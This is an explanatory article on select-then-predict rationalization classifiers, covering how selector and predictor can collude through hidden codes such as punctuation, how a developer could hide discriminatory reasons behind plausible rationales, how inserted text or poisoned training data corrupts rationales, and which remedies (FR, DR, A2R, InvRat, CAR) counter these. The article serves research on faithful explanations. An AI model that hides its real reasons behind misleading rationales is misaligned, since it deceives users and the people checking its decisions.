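# How select-then-predict models can be kept from choosing misleading rationales

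## What select-then-predict models are and how their explanations can mislead

A select-then-predict model is a classifier made of two neural networks that run in sequence. The selector takes in the whole input, such as a product review, and picks out a small part of it, called the rationale. The predictor receives only the rationale and outputs the label, so a developer can show users the rationale as the explanation for that label, for example as the words that led the model to rate a review negative.

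Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the design with fields such as medicine in mind, where someone has to check why a model made a prediction. Papers since then have also called the selector a generator, rationalizer, explainer or prover, and the predictor an encoder, classifier or verifier. The design is still in use. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, train such models on film reviews and small photographs. They also give the usual reason for preferring it to popular tools such as LIME and SHAP: those tools analyse a finished model from outside, so the features they flag may not be the ones the model relied on.

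Training can produce a rationale that is short and sufficient for a correct prediction but gives a false idea of why the label holds.

### One beer review, step by step

Much of this research uses beer reviews. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) includes a short one. It opens with "dark-brown/black color" and continues "with a huge tan head that gradually collapses, leaving thick lacing," where lacing is the foam that clings to the glass. The review's label, which covers only the beer's appearance, is positive.

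The model first splits the review into tokens, meaning words and punctuation marks. Counting "dark-brown/black" as one, there are 15. Each token becomes a vector of numbers, and the 15 vectors together form the input X. The selector processes all of X and outputs, for each token, a probability of selecting it. A draw from those probabilities yields the mask M, a string of 15 zeros and ones. Suppose the ones fall on "huge", "tan", "thick" and "lacing":

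0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 0

The rationale is Z = M ⊙ X, where ⊙ multiplies each token's vector by its entry in the mask. The four selected tokens pass through unchanged and the other eleven become vectors of zeros. The predictor takes Z and outputs a probability that the review is positive. Training compares this output with the true label and adjusts the weights of both networks to shrink the error. Lei and colleagues predicted star ratings and used the squared error, while later work mostly predicts a positive or negative label and uses cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the true label.

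The selector is trained without labels showing which words are the right ones. It learns only from how well the predictor does with the words it picks, and the predictor learns only from those words. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem.

Left to the prediction error alone, the selector could simply pass the whole review along, so the developer adds a penalty on the shape of the mask. Lei and colleagues charged for every selected token. The version now in wide use comes from Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, and sets a target instead:

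λ₁·| ‖M‖/l − s | + λ₂·Σ|Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁|

Here ‖M‖ is the number of selected tokens, l is the length of the text, and s is the sparsity the developer wants, for instance 0.2. The first term grows as the selected share moves away from s. The second counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1, so it favours phrases over scattered words. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term matters relative to the prediction error. For the mask above, with s = 0.2, the first term is |4/15 − 3/15| = 1/15 and the second is 4. If the mask had instead selected four isolated words from the middle of the review, the second term would be 8.

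Gradient descent can't be applied directly to a mask of zeros and ones because there is no slope to follow. Trying every mask is impractical, since 15 tokens already allow 32,768 masks and the average beer review has about 145 tokens. Lei and colleagues therefore sampled a few masks at a time and shifted probability towards those with lower loss. Most later systems use the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation of the random draw that gradients can pass through.

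The method did well in its first trials. On the appearance aspect, Lei and colleagues' model selected 14% of the words, and 96% of those were in sentences that human annotators had tied to appearance. A baseline that ranked words by attention (the weight a network assigns to each word) reached 81%. This measure is lenient, though, because it counts any word from the right sentence as correct, whether or not the word bears on the rating.

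### What the design guarantees and what it leaves open

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu et al., 2025) describes the main attraction of the design as a "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected text contributes nothing to the predictor's output. This guarantee holds because the mask multiplies unselected words by zero. If the mask leaves out the word "gross", the predictor cannot have responded to it.

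The predictor receives only the selected tokens, but unselected text can still affect the label indirectly, through the choice of mask. The selector had the whole review as input, including "gross", so its choice of tokens may depend on that word. This is called encoding, meaning that the pattern of selection carries information about the label beyond what the selected words convey.

The design also does not guarantee that the selected text is the reason for the label. Even a selector that does not encode the label in its choice of words can select misleading text because of correlations in the data. In the beer reviews, the ratings for different aspects rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 63.5%, so words about smell help predict the score for looks. A model that selects those words to predict looks is exploiting a spurious correlation, a statistical link that does not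 reflect why the label holds. Lei and colleagues dealt with this by choosing a subset of reviews in which the ratings diverge.

### The comma-and-period code

Chang and colleagues give the standard illustration of how badly the selection can go wrong. Nearly every review contains at least one comma and one period. A selector could work out internally whether a review is positive, then pick a single period if it is and a single comma if it is negative. The predictor would only need to learn that a period means positive and a comma means negative, and it would be as accurate as the selector.

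The training loss does not penalize this scheme, because the prediction error is zero and the rationale is about as short as it can be. If the target s requires more tokens, any filler tokens will satisfy it. Yet a user who asks why the model predicted a high rating for the beer gets a punctuation mark as the explanation. Papers call this outcome degeneration or collusion, though "collusion" should not suggest intent. Training rewards any pair of networks that predicts well together, and using a private code is one way to do that.

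Liu and colleagues describe the underlying fault in terms of probability. In the dataset, periods are uncorrelated with the label, so the chance that a review containing a period is positive equals the overall share of positive reviews. But when this selector chooses a period as the rationale, the chance that the review is positive is 1. The selector has created a correlation that is absent from the data. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier researchers overlooked this because they treated pairs of rationale and label as samples from the original data, when they are samples from the data as filtered by one particular selector.

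The selector can encode the class without special symbols. Yu and colleagues describe a variant in which the selector picks the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other. The predictor can then ignore what the word is and classify the text by the word's position.

### Where misleading rationales come from

A misleading rationale may be unintended, or the developer or an outsider may have intended it. The difference matters for prevention because a safeguard that the developer builds into training does not protect against a developer who wants to mislead.

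The most direct evidence is for collusion in ordinary training. Yu and colleagues trained the original 2016 design on short appearance reviews, penalising rationales that took up more than 20% of the words or broke into more than three pieces. The model tended to select colour words. For the review above, its whole rationale was "dark-brown/black color". Most appearance reviews begin with the colour, so the two networks could sort colours into a positive and a negative set and use them as signals. The shape penalty does not discourage this. With s at 0.2, those two tokens receive the same length penalty as "huge tan" plus "thick lacing", 1/15, and a lower continuity penalty, 1 against 4. Accuracy on held-out reviews was 76.4%, against 82.3% for a model that read the full text. Yu and colleagues take the colour words as a clue to collusion and the drop in accuracy as a sign that the colour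 code generalises poorly. That reading is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since some colours may really please drinkers more than others.

Liu and colleagues report a starker case, which they admit to having cherry-picked, in which the model correctly predicted a positive label for appearance from a beer review, but the rationale was a single period. To isolate the predictor's part in the problem, they also trained a selector on the shape penalty alone, so that it picked 10% of each text without regard to the label, and then trained a predictor on those fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so they held little real sentiment. The high accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews, which suggests that the predictor had mostly memorised quirks of the training data rather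 than learned a working code. Still, if a predictor can fit noise, training will reinforce a selector's choice of noise.

A developer could also use the same mechanism to hide a model's reasons deliberately. Suppose a bank wants to turn down applicants from certain districts without admitting it. It could train the selector to detect the address, then pick a weak sentence about income for those applicants and a strong one for everyone else. The predictor would base its decision on the income sentence, and the address would never appear in the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this kind of selector dominant because it determines the outcome itself, then picks a rationale that leads the predictor to it. The evidence that developers could train one on purpose comes mostly from work on attention. DeYoung, Jain and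 colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, cite a finding by Pruthi and colleagues that models can easily learn deceptive attention weights. This finding applies to select-then-predict models only by analogy, because attention leaves every word available to the network, while hard selection gives the predictor only the selected words.

An outsider who cannot change the training code may still be able to edit the input. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) show two such edits to a beer review. Inserting "the tea looks horrible." makes the selector pick "tea", "smell" and "grain", and the predicted label is wrong. Inserting the meaningless string "yet coincidentally first as given" leaves the label correct but makes the rationale obviously wrong. An outsider could instead edit the training data, for example by adding a rare phrase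 to many positive reviews. Training on that data would reward the selector for picking the phrase, even without collusion. Zhang and colleagues attack only finished models, so their results do not cover poisoned training data.

### Two distinctions

The two insertions show the difference between prediction robustness and explanation robustness. A model has prediction robustness if its label stays the same when someone tampers with the input, and explanation robustness if its rationale stays the same and remains sensible. The tea sentence breaks prediction robustness, while the meaningless string breaks only explanation robustness. A developer who monitors only accuracy would notice the tea sentence but miss the meaningless string, and attacks aimed at the rationale exploit this gap.

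The other distinction is between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to people. DeYoung and colleagues note that agreement with human-marked rationales measures plausibility but does not establish whether the model relied on the marked words.

Faithfulness is more complicated in select-then-predict models. In the comma-and-period code, the comma is an implausible rationale, but it is faithful to the predictor, which used only the comma. It is not faithful to the whole model, because the selector used the entire review to choose the comma. Papers that call the design faithful by construction mean that the rationale is faithful to the predictor. Liu and colleagues also require the rationale to be faithful to the dataset, meaning that the selected text is responsible for the label in the original data and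 not just in the version the selector creates.

Plausibility does not rule out a code for the label either. If each review contained two phrases about appearance, a selector could pick the earlier phrase for positive reviews and the later one for negative reviews. Every rationale would be about appearance and overlap heavily with human marks, but its position would reveal the label. A code made of sensible phrases would be much harder to spot than one made of punctuation, which is the textbook example because its fault is visible.

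### The datasets

The experiments repeatedly use five text datasets. People marked the rationales in all five, at least in the test portion, and the models usually train without seeing those rationales. The figures below come from Zhang and colleagues, who use the appearance aspect for beer and the location aspect for hotels.

| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Share of text marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
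| Beer | Is the review positive about this aspect? | 143 | 18.3% |
| Hotel | Is the review positive about this aspect? | 155 | 8.5% |
| Movies | Is the film review positive? | 777 | 19.7% |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to the question correct, given the document? | 300 | 19.4% |
| FEVER | Does the document support or refute the claim? | 286 | 22.1% |

The beer reviews come from the website BeerAdvocate, where users score appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. They are useful for studying rationales because a good selector for appearance should not pick sentences about the other aspects. It also helps that the reviews exist in two versions, the raw set with its correlated ratings and the subset that Lei and colleagues cleaned. One weakness is that almost all the human-annotated test reviews for appearance are positive. Liu and colleagues report 923 positive and 13 negative, so a model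 that labelled everything positive would be right 98.6% of the time, and overlap with human marks on this set is almost no evidence of what the selector does with negative reviews. The hotel sets are balanced, with 104 positive and 96 negative reviews for location, but small.

Movies, MultiRC and FEVER belong to ERASER, the benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues assembled from existing datasets. MultiRC's questions are designed to require information from several sentences, so no single phrase should be enough. The benchmark drops FEVER's original third label, which was for claims without enough evidence. *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (2021) points out that the human marks in MultiRC and FEVER show where the information needed for the answer lies. A selector that misses them has therefore missed the evidence. Missing the marks in a film review is less serious, because sentiment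 may be spread over dozens of sentences and two sensible people can mark different ones. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, is 0.71 for Movies, 0.73 for MultiRC and 0.85 for FEVER.

### The rival views

Researchers disagree about which part of this arrangement to repair, and some doubt that repair is possible.

- One view blames the predictor, which will learn from any trivial token that happens to track the label, and proposes to constrain it, for instance by having it share an encoder with the selector.
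- Liu and colleagues would train a rival selector to attack the predictor by hunting for selections that flip its output, and then teach the predictor to treat those selections as noise.
- Supporters of the Merlin-Arthur classifier, a design modelled on interactive proofs, want measured guarantees: how often a helpful selector convinces the predictor of the right class (completeness), and how rarely a hostile one convinces it of a wrong class (soundness).
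- Others hold that the selector must be stopped from encoding the answer, because even a single selected feature can carry the label.
- A more practical line of work, which Chen, He and colleagues (2022) opened in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, treats the mask as a filter and tries to train the selector to ignore inserted text.
- Sceptics, Jacovi and Goldberg among them, reply that selection alone does not make an explanation trustworthy, since the selector may have made the real decision out of sight.

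## The view that the predictor must be constrained

Supporters of this view trace collusion to a predictor that learns too readily. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the predictor is powerful enough to recognise any trivial pattern that differs between the rationales of opposite classes. The selector gets its training signal only through the predictor, so once the predictor has learned to use such patterns, the selector can lower the loss by choosing rationales that contain more of them.

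*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this loop with a review labelled negative for aroma. The reviewer complains that "stale cereal grains dominate", but the original 2016 design selects only a hyphen and still predicts the right label. Early in training, the selector picks words more or less at random and may happen to pick hyphens from negative reviews. The predictor then learns to associate hyphens with the negative label. Because it has had little training on the phrase about grain, a hyphen now produces a lower loss than that phrase, so the selector shifts towards hyphens.

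Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, expect the problem to get worse with stronger selectors. A selector with more capacity can infer the label itself, and over many rounds of training it also adapts to quirks of the predictor that no person would notice.

The colour-word experiment in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* is the main early evidence for this view. When the researchers added their remedies under the same limits, accuracy recovered from 76.4% to 80.4%. The rationale for the dark-brown beer changed from its colour to "huge tan" and "thick lacing". For a negative review, the original design picked "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no", while the new one picked "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

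### Testing the text that the selector leaves out

If the selector signals the label through a code, the real evidence remains in the unselected text. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second, "complement" predictor, which learns to predict the label from only the unselected words, (1 − M) ⊙ X. They train the selector to make choices that help the first predictor succeed and make the second fail.

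Let L_p be the cross-entropy of the predictor and L_c that of the complement predictor. Each predictor minimises its own loss. The selector minimises

L_p + λ · max(L_p − L_c + h, 0) + penalties on length and continuity

The middle term is zero only when the complement predictor's loss exceeds the predictor's by at least the margin h. Suppose h is 0.5 and the two networks use the comma-and-period code, so that L_p is 0.1. The unselected text still contains "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", so L_c might be 0.2, and the term adds 0.4 to the selector's loss. If the selector moves those phrases into the rationale, the complement predictor can do no better than chance, so on balanced data its loss rises to about 0.69 and the term drops to zero.

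Yu and colleagues prove that a rationale minimises this loss if it is short, sufficient to predict the label, and clearly more informative about the label than the rest of the input. The proof describes the best possible solution but does not show that training finds it. Work on the Merlin-Arthur classifier also includes a counterexample to complement control.

Their other change, the introspective selector, was meant to raise accuracy. A separate classifier first reads the whole text and predicts the label, and the selector also receives that prediction. The selector then has the information it needs to pass the label to the predictor in code, as they acknowledge. In their test on full beer reviews, with 10% of the words selected, the introspective selector alone raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1%. But the share of selected words from sentences about appearance fell from 86.1% to 68.4%.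 Adding the complement predictor raised that share to 85.7%, with accuracy at 86.2%.

So complement control repaired most of the damage that introspection had done. It helped the original design less. The share of on-topic words rose only from 86.1% to 86.5%, although with 20% of the words selected, the share of human-marked words that the model found rose from 80.0% to 85.2%.

The rationales also left out a good deal of evidence. On the short appearance reviews, the complement predictor still predicted the label correctly 73.6% of the time under the full method, compared with the roughly 51% expected if nothing useful were left. The limit of eight words in four pieces probably explains part of this. Two human evaluators read the reviews with the rationale blanked out and guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time for the full method and 63.5% for the original design. They reported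 having too little information in 54.0% and 43.5% of cases, respectively.

### How two networks lock each other in place

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), by the same four researchers, argues that a poor selection can persist even if it encodes nothing, because the predictor has trained only on that selection. The paper calls this interlocking.

Their example has an input of two sentences, of which X₁ says more about the label than X₂. The selector can pick either sentence and the predictor can specialise in either. Both networks receive the same payoff, which is the negative of the prediction loss:

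| | Predictor fitted to X₁ | Predictor fitted to X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks X₁ | −1 | −10 |
| Selector picks X₂ | −20 | −2 |

The payoff is highest, at −1, when both networks use X₁. But suppose training begins badly and both settle on X₂, for a payoff of −2. If the selector alone switches to X₁, it gives the predictor a sentence that the predictor cannot process, and the payoff drops to −10. If the predictor alone switches, the payoff drops to −20. This is a Nash equilibrium: neither network can raise the payoff by switching alone, so both stay on the worse sentence.

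The same numbers show why gradient descent does not escape. Let p be the probability that the selector picks X₁. The expected loss is 20 − 19p with a predictor fitted to X₁ and 2 + 8p with a predictor fitted to X₂. If the predictor always adapts to whichever loss is lower, the loss rises from 2 at p = 0 to about 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falls to 1 at p = 1. A selector that starts at p = 0 would therefore have to increase the loss until p reached 2/3.

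The loss has this shape in general because, for any fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight line in p, and taking the lowest of several straight lines at each point always gives a concave curve, one that bulges upwards. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* proves that the training loss of the standard design is concave in the selection probabilities. Its low points therefore tend to lie in the corners, where the selector always makes the same choice, good or bad.

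Soft attention, which gives every sentence some weight instead of keeping or dropping it, has a better-behaved loss under certain assumptions. Because the predictor receives both sentences, it learns to use both. However, the weights are a poor explanation, because the worse sentence may get more weight at the lowest loss, and a sentence with a small weight can still affect the output.

The proposed remedy, A2R (short for attention-to-rationale), uses soft attention in training and hard selection afterwards. The selector outputs one set of attention weights. An attention-based predictor processes the whole text under those weights, while the ordinary predictor receives only the most heavily weighted part. With L_a for the loss of the attention-based predictor and L_p for that of the ordinary one, the objectives are:

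- ordinary predictor: L_p + λ · JS
- selector and attention-based predictor: L_a + λ · JS

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two predictors' outputs are and equals zero when they agree. This term keeps the attention weights from drifting towards something the ordinary predictor can't use. No gradient flows from the ordinary predictor back to the selector, so the selector learns from a network that has access to the full text. After training, the developer discards the attention-based predictor, and unselected words again contribute nothing to the final predictor's output.

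To test this, the researchers induced interlocking by training the predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review before normal training began. First sentences usually describe appearance, so they are almost never the right rationale for aroma or palate. The researchers scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when the selection covers the human-marked words and includes little else. After 20 rounds of this pretraining, the original design scored 11.0 on aroma and A2R scored 46.3. On palate, both scored 0.6.

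A2R failed on palate even with λ at zero, when the selector learns only from soft attention and should be immune to interlocking. The authors suspect that the predictor had become so confident that its gradients had almost vanished. If so, these models can get stuck for reasons other than concavity.

### Changing how the predictor learns

A2R and complement control both add a third network. Liu, Wang and colleagues argued in *FR* that such additions only partly correct a spoiled predictor, because the predictor still learns faster than the selector. In their experiments with the original design, rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate (the size of its training steps) was about a fifth of the selector's. They considered tuning the learning rates by hand too laborious and proposed a structural change instead.

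Folded rationalization (FR) makes the selector and the predictor share one encoder, the part of the network that turns words into vectors. The encoder first processes the full review, and a small linear layer uses the result to score each token for selection. The same encoder then processes the selected tokens, and another linear layer predicts the label. Because the encoder must represent whole reviews well enough to choose among their words, it has less freedom to specialise in hyphens.

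Liu and colleagues also offer a proof. They call a token uninformative if adding it to any subset of the review leaves the probability of the label unchanged. If a model has reached the lowest possible loss, adding such a token to a review should not change its prediction. From this they infer that the selector's choices among the original tokens do not change either. They then infer that the shared encoder gives the same representation to every rationale made up of uninformative tokens. The predictor would have to give all these rationales the same output, so punctuation could not work as a code.

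The weak step is inferring equal selections from equal predictions, because two different selections can lead to the same prediction. A pair of networks that colludes perfectly also reaches the lowest loss. The authors list the reliance on a perfectly fitted model as a limitation. The evidence for FR is therefore mainly experimental.

One of those experiments comes close to a direct test of collusion. The researchers first trained the selector to signal the class with a simple code, picking the first token of a review for one class and leaving it out for the other. They then began joint training from that selector. On palate, with a code that was right about 75% of the time, the original design's F1 fell to 8.8 while its accuracy stayed at 87.6%. FR reached an F1 of 51.0. This is good evidence that FR learns to select sensible text despite the bad start, but weaker evidence that the code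 has gone, because human-marked palate rationales are about 18 tokens long and one extra token would barely lower the score.

FR does not change the rest of the design, so a developer can combine it with other safeguards. Liu and colleagues' 2025 method for attacking the predictor also runs on top of FR.

A year later, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) turned the learning-rate finding into a method, DR, in *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*. DR keeps the two networks separate and sets the predictor's learning rate to the selector's rate multiplied by ‖M‖/l, the share of the text that the selector picks. If the selector picks 18% of the words, the predictor learns at 18% of the selector's rate. They chose this rule on the intuition that the less information a predictor has, the more cautiously it should be trained, and they admit that no theory singles it out. Other ratios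 below 1 worked about as well.

There is a theory for why slowing the predictor should help at all. It uses the Lipschitz constant, L, which is the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that caused it. A predictor with a small L is smooth, so similar inputs get similar outputs. Take one rationale from a negative review and one from a positive review, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the predictor's errors on them. The two outputs differ by 1 − ε₁ − ε₂, so the distance d between the rationales must satisfy

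d ≥ (1 − ε₁ − ε₂) / L

If the prediction error is 0.1 on each class, a predictor with Lipschitz constant L = 20 needs rationales from the two classes to be at least 0.04 apart, while one with L = 2 needs them to be at least 0.4 apart. A comma and a period are close in meaning, whereas "pretty gross" and "thick lacing" are far apart, so a predictor with a small L cannot separate the classes confidently unless the selector gives it meaningful text. On hotel reviews, Liu and colleagues confirmed that randomly chosen fragments from positive and negative reviews lie much closer together than the passages people had marked as rationales.

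They then tested the theory separately from the method by capping the predictor's Lipschitz constant directly with spectral normalisation, a standard technique. F1 rose on all three aspects of the beer reviews, for instance from 73.2 to 76.7 on appearance, but accuracy fell from 83.3% to 80.1%. A slower learning rate also kept the constant small, but without the loss of accuracy.

DR's most striking result involves larger, pretrained language models. When the researchers replaced the small networks with BERT on the appearance reviews, F1 fell from 72.3 to 14.7 for the original design and from 82.8 to 29.8 for FR, while DR scored 85.0. With ELECTRA, another pretrained model, DR scored 87.2 and FR 14.6. This fits the diagnosis, since a more powerful predictor should be better at predicting from uninformative text. But Liu and colleagues call the difficulty with pretrained models mysterious,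 and ordinary training instability could produce the same pattern.

Storek and colleagues changed the predictor's input instead. During training, their method replaces some of the selected words with random words from the vocabulary before the rationale reaches the predictor. A word's chance of replacement depends on its TF-IDF score w, which is high for words that are frequent in one document but rare in others:

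p · |d| · (w_max − w) / Σ(w_max − w)

Here |d| is the number of words in the document, w_max is the highest score in it, and the sum is over all its words. The average chance of replacement is p, which the researchers set to 0.2 for film reviews. Common words such as "the" have a higher chance than that, and distinctive words a lower one. If a comma marks the negative class, it is now often replaced before it reaches the predictor, which makes the code unreliable. The developer switches the noise off after training.

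The method works against codes made of common words. It would not stop a code based on position, such as the first-word and last-word code, because each replacement takes the same position as the original word. Even when the model is not using a code, the noise sometimes makes it skip words like "film" that belong in the rationale.

Storek and colleagues' results support their claim about powerful selectors. They used BERT as the selector in an A2R-style model on film reviews. Without noise, a fine-tuned BERT produced worse rationales than one with frozen weights, with an F1 of 27.6 against 30.0. With noise, the fine-tuned BERT reached 33.3 and the frozen one only 30.5. The gains from noise were smaller on the ERASER benchmark, from 36.4 to 38.6 on Movies, from 19.3 to 23.8 on MultiRC and from 36.7 to 39.5 on FEVER, where accuracy fell from 82.1% to 78.2%.

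### How large the gains are

The papers report the following changes in F1, relative to the original design, on the decorrelated beer reviews. The figures for the complement predictor come from the A2R experiments.

| Remedy | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement predictor | 72.8 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 66.7 | 51.0 → 50.3 |
| A2R | 72.8 → 72.9 | 65.9 → 70.0 | 51.0 → 58.0 |
| FR | 72.3 → 82.8 | 58.1 → 73.4 | 65.5 → 67.0 |
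| DR | 73.2 → 84.5 | 64.9 → 77.3 | 61.5 → 67.4 |

FR and DR also improved on the original design on hotel reviews. For location, F1 rose from 47.1 with the original design to 57.1 with FR and 57.0 with DR. For service, it rose from 33.5 to 44.8 with FR and 47.2 with DR, and for cleanliness, from 31.6 to 38.7 with FR and 41.8 with DR.

The starting points in the table are all scores for the same 2016 design, yet its score on palate ranges from 51.0 to 65.5 depending on who ran it. That 14.5-point spread is larger than any of the gains on palate. Some of it comes from the unit of selection, since the A2R experiments on beer selected whole sentences and the later ones selected tokens. When Liu and colleagues reran A2R with tokens for the FR paper, it scored 57.4 on palate, below the original design's 65.5. The improvements from FR and DR on appearance and aroma are large enough to take seriously,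 but the ranking of the older methods is not stable.

F1 is also an indirect measure of collusion. The marked palate reviews are nearly as one-sided as the appearance ones, with 785 positive and 20 negative, so a selector could pick uninformative text for every negative review and its F1 would barely drop. These scores also don't measure the effect of tampering with the input, which Zhang and colleagues later tested on both FR and DR.

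Another problem with the beer data is that its owners withdrew it from circulation at BeerAdvocate's request, according to Storek and colleagues, who built a replacement. The replacement has 40,000 IMDb film reviews for training and 2,000 human-marked reviews from ERASER for testing. Liu and colleagues were still using the beer reviews in 2025.

### Correlations that are already in the data

In all the cases so far, the fault arises during training, from the interaction between the two networks. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addresses correlations that exist before training begins, such as those between the aspect ratings in the raw beer reviews. However well the predictor processes the rationale, it cannot detect from it that a sentence about taste is the wrong reason for a smell rating.

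Chang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three yes-or-no features: what the reviewer writes about smell, about the beer overall and about palate. They choose the probabilities so that each feature predicts the smell rating correctly 90% of the time. The three are therefore equally good rationales if judged only by how well they predict the rating.

Comparing data from different environments can separate remarks about smell from remarks about palate or the beer overall. Suppose the data comes from two brands of beer, and the second smells good 60% of the time instead of 50%. A positive remark about smell still means a positive rating 90% of the time, because smell causes the rating. But the figure rises to 92.6% for a positive overall remark and 91.2% for a positive palate remark, so their link to the rating depends on the environment.

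The method, InvRat, looks for rationales whose link to the label stays the same. It trains two predictors on the rationale, one of which also receives the name of the environment. If L_i is the loss of the predictor without that information and L_e the loss of the predictor with it, the selector minimises

L_i + λ · h(L_i − L_e)

where h is an increasing function, for instance one that returns the gap when it is positive and zero otherwise. If knowing the environment helps to predict the label, the link between rationale and label must vary, and the selector pays for the gap. The method needs environments that differ in the right way. Had both brands smelled good equally often, and been alike in everything else, the gap would have been zero for all three features.

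In one experiment, Chang and colleagues added a comma or a period to film reviews. The comma went with positive reviews 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other. In the test data they reversed the link, to 10% and 30%. The original design selected the added punctuation in 78.24% of test reviews and was 72.25% accurate. InvRat never selected it and was 87.05% accurate.

In another experiment, the models were trained on the raw beer reviews with the strongest correlations between aspects, sorted into two environments by correlation strength. With 20 words selected, F1 on appearance was 12.3 for the original design, 14.5 with a complement predictor and 53.5 for InvRat. On palate, the scores were 21.6, 22.6 and 48.0. InvRat's advantage was smaller on aroma, where the complement predictor scored slightly higher with 10 words selected. Accuracy on the validation reviews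 differed much less. For appearance at 20 words, it was 77.7%, 82.6% and 81.3%, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the complement predictor despite its F1 of 14.5.

Complement control can make this kind of error worse. Chang and colleagues left it out of the punctuation experiment because it would obviously fail. If an added comma remains in the unselected text, the complement predictor can use it to guess the label, so the selector has to include the comma in the rationale.

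The other remedies don't discourage the selection of such features. A sentence about taste is informative about smell under FR's definition, because it changes the probability of the label. DR favors rationales that are far apart in meaning, as praise and complaints about taste are. Noise injection leaves most distinctive words in place, and A2R's attention-based predictor gains accuracy from any correlated sentence. The FR and DR experiments on beer reviews use the decorrelated subset, so their scores don't measure this problem.

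A2R does offer partial help when the spurious feature is the weaker predictor. Its developers added punctuation to the first sentence of the reviews. The punctuation matched the aroma label 80% of the time, making it less predictive than the real evidence. The original design chose the first sentence in 99.9% of test reviews, while A2R chose it in 29.8%. A2R could avoid the punctuation because better evidence was available elsewhere. In Chang and colleagues' example, all three features predict equally well, so A2R would have no better evidence to choose.

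Invariance has the opposite weakness. Suppose the two networks use the comma-and-period code for every brand of beer. The predictor then makes no errors with or without the brand name, so L_i and L_e are both zero, and so is the penalty. This is consistent with the punctuation experiment, where the commas were part of the data and their link to the label changed between environments. A selector that creates its own code can keep that link constant.

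A developer worried about both faults would need both kinds of remedy, but it is not yet known how well they combine. Liu and colleagues write that sharing an encoder may not be best for designs with extra modules, and that DR's learning-rate rule needs further work before it fits other variants.

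## The view that a rival selector should attack the predictor during training

The remedies in the last section either limit what the predictor can learn or check the text that the selector leaves out. Another group of researchers trains a second selector to make the predictor fail. This rival selector picks about as many words from the same reviews as the first, but training rewards it when the predictor gives the wrong answer.

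In the comma-and-period code, a lone period means positive. Periods appear equally often in both classes, so they are useless as evidence, and the hostile selector can always pick one from a negative review and make the predictor label that review positive. It will seldom find "thick lacing" in a review by someone who disliked the look of the beer. If the developer also trains the predictor to resist these attacks, a code becomes less useful, while real evidence keeps most of its value.

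### CAR: two selectors for every label

Chang and colleagues built an early version of this in 2019, in the same paper as the comma-and-period example. They were addressing a different problem, that reviews often contain both praise and criticism, which a single rationale lumps together. Their method, class-wise adversarial rationalization (CAR), instead looks for the best evidence for each label, whether or not that label is right.

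For the positive label, CAR trains three networks. The factual selector picks words from positive reviews, and the counterfactual selector picks words from negative ones. A discriminator replaces the predictor. It receives a rationale, but not its origin, and outputs d, the probability that the factual selector produced it. Three more networks do the same for the negative label.

Let Z_f be a factual rationale and Z_c a counterfactual one. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the discriminator minimises

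−½ · E[log d(Z_f)] − ½ · E[log(1 − d(Z_c))]

where E is the average over reviews. This loss is low when d is near 1 for factual rationales and near 0 for counterfactual ones. Both selectors are trained to raise d on their own rationales, under limits on length and continuity. The factual selector and the discriminator therefore want the same thing, and the counterfactual selector works against both.

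In practice, one network per label serves as both selectors, and the review's true label is an extra input that switches it between the two roles. A new review has no known label, so the developer runs both networks in factual mode and gets a rationale for each label. For one beer with a positive appearance rating, CAR's positive rationale was "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention", and its negative one was "really light body like water". The negative rationale is a real criticism, but it is about how the beer feels in the mouth rather than its appearance.

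### Why punctuation codes lose

A selector can pick a word only if the review contains it. The counterfactual selector can therefore copy the factual selector's habits only up to a ceiling, which for each word is the share of negative reviews that contain it. Chang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, its best strategy is to pick each word at the rate

min(factual selector's rate, share of negative reviews containing the word)

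Suppose the factual selector picks a period from every positive review. Every negative review also contains a period, so the counterfactual selector matches it exactly. The discriminator then cannot tell the two selections apart, so its best output is 0.5.

Suppose the factual selector picks "thick lacing" whenever it can, and the phrase appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. The counterfactual selector can then pick it in at most 5% of negative reviews. When the phrase is in the rationale, the best discriminator outputs 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 0.86. When it is missing, the output is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95), or about 0.42. Averaged over positive reviews, the factual selector scores 0.55, compared with 0.50 when it picks the period. The advantage is small for one phrase, but it grows as the selector adds other phrases that are more common in positive reviews.

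In the proof, a word that the counterfactual selector can match neither raises nor lowers the score, so the factual selector gains nothing by leaving out filler until the length limit is tight enough to force a choice. Its best strategy is then to drop the filler and keep the words that best distinguish the class.

### What CAR's theory assumes

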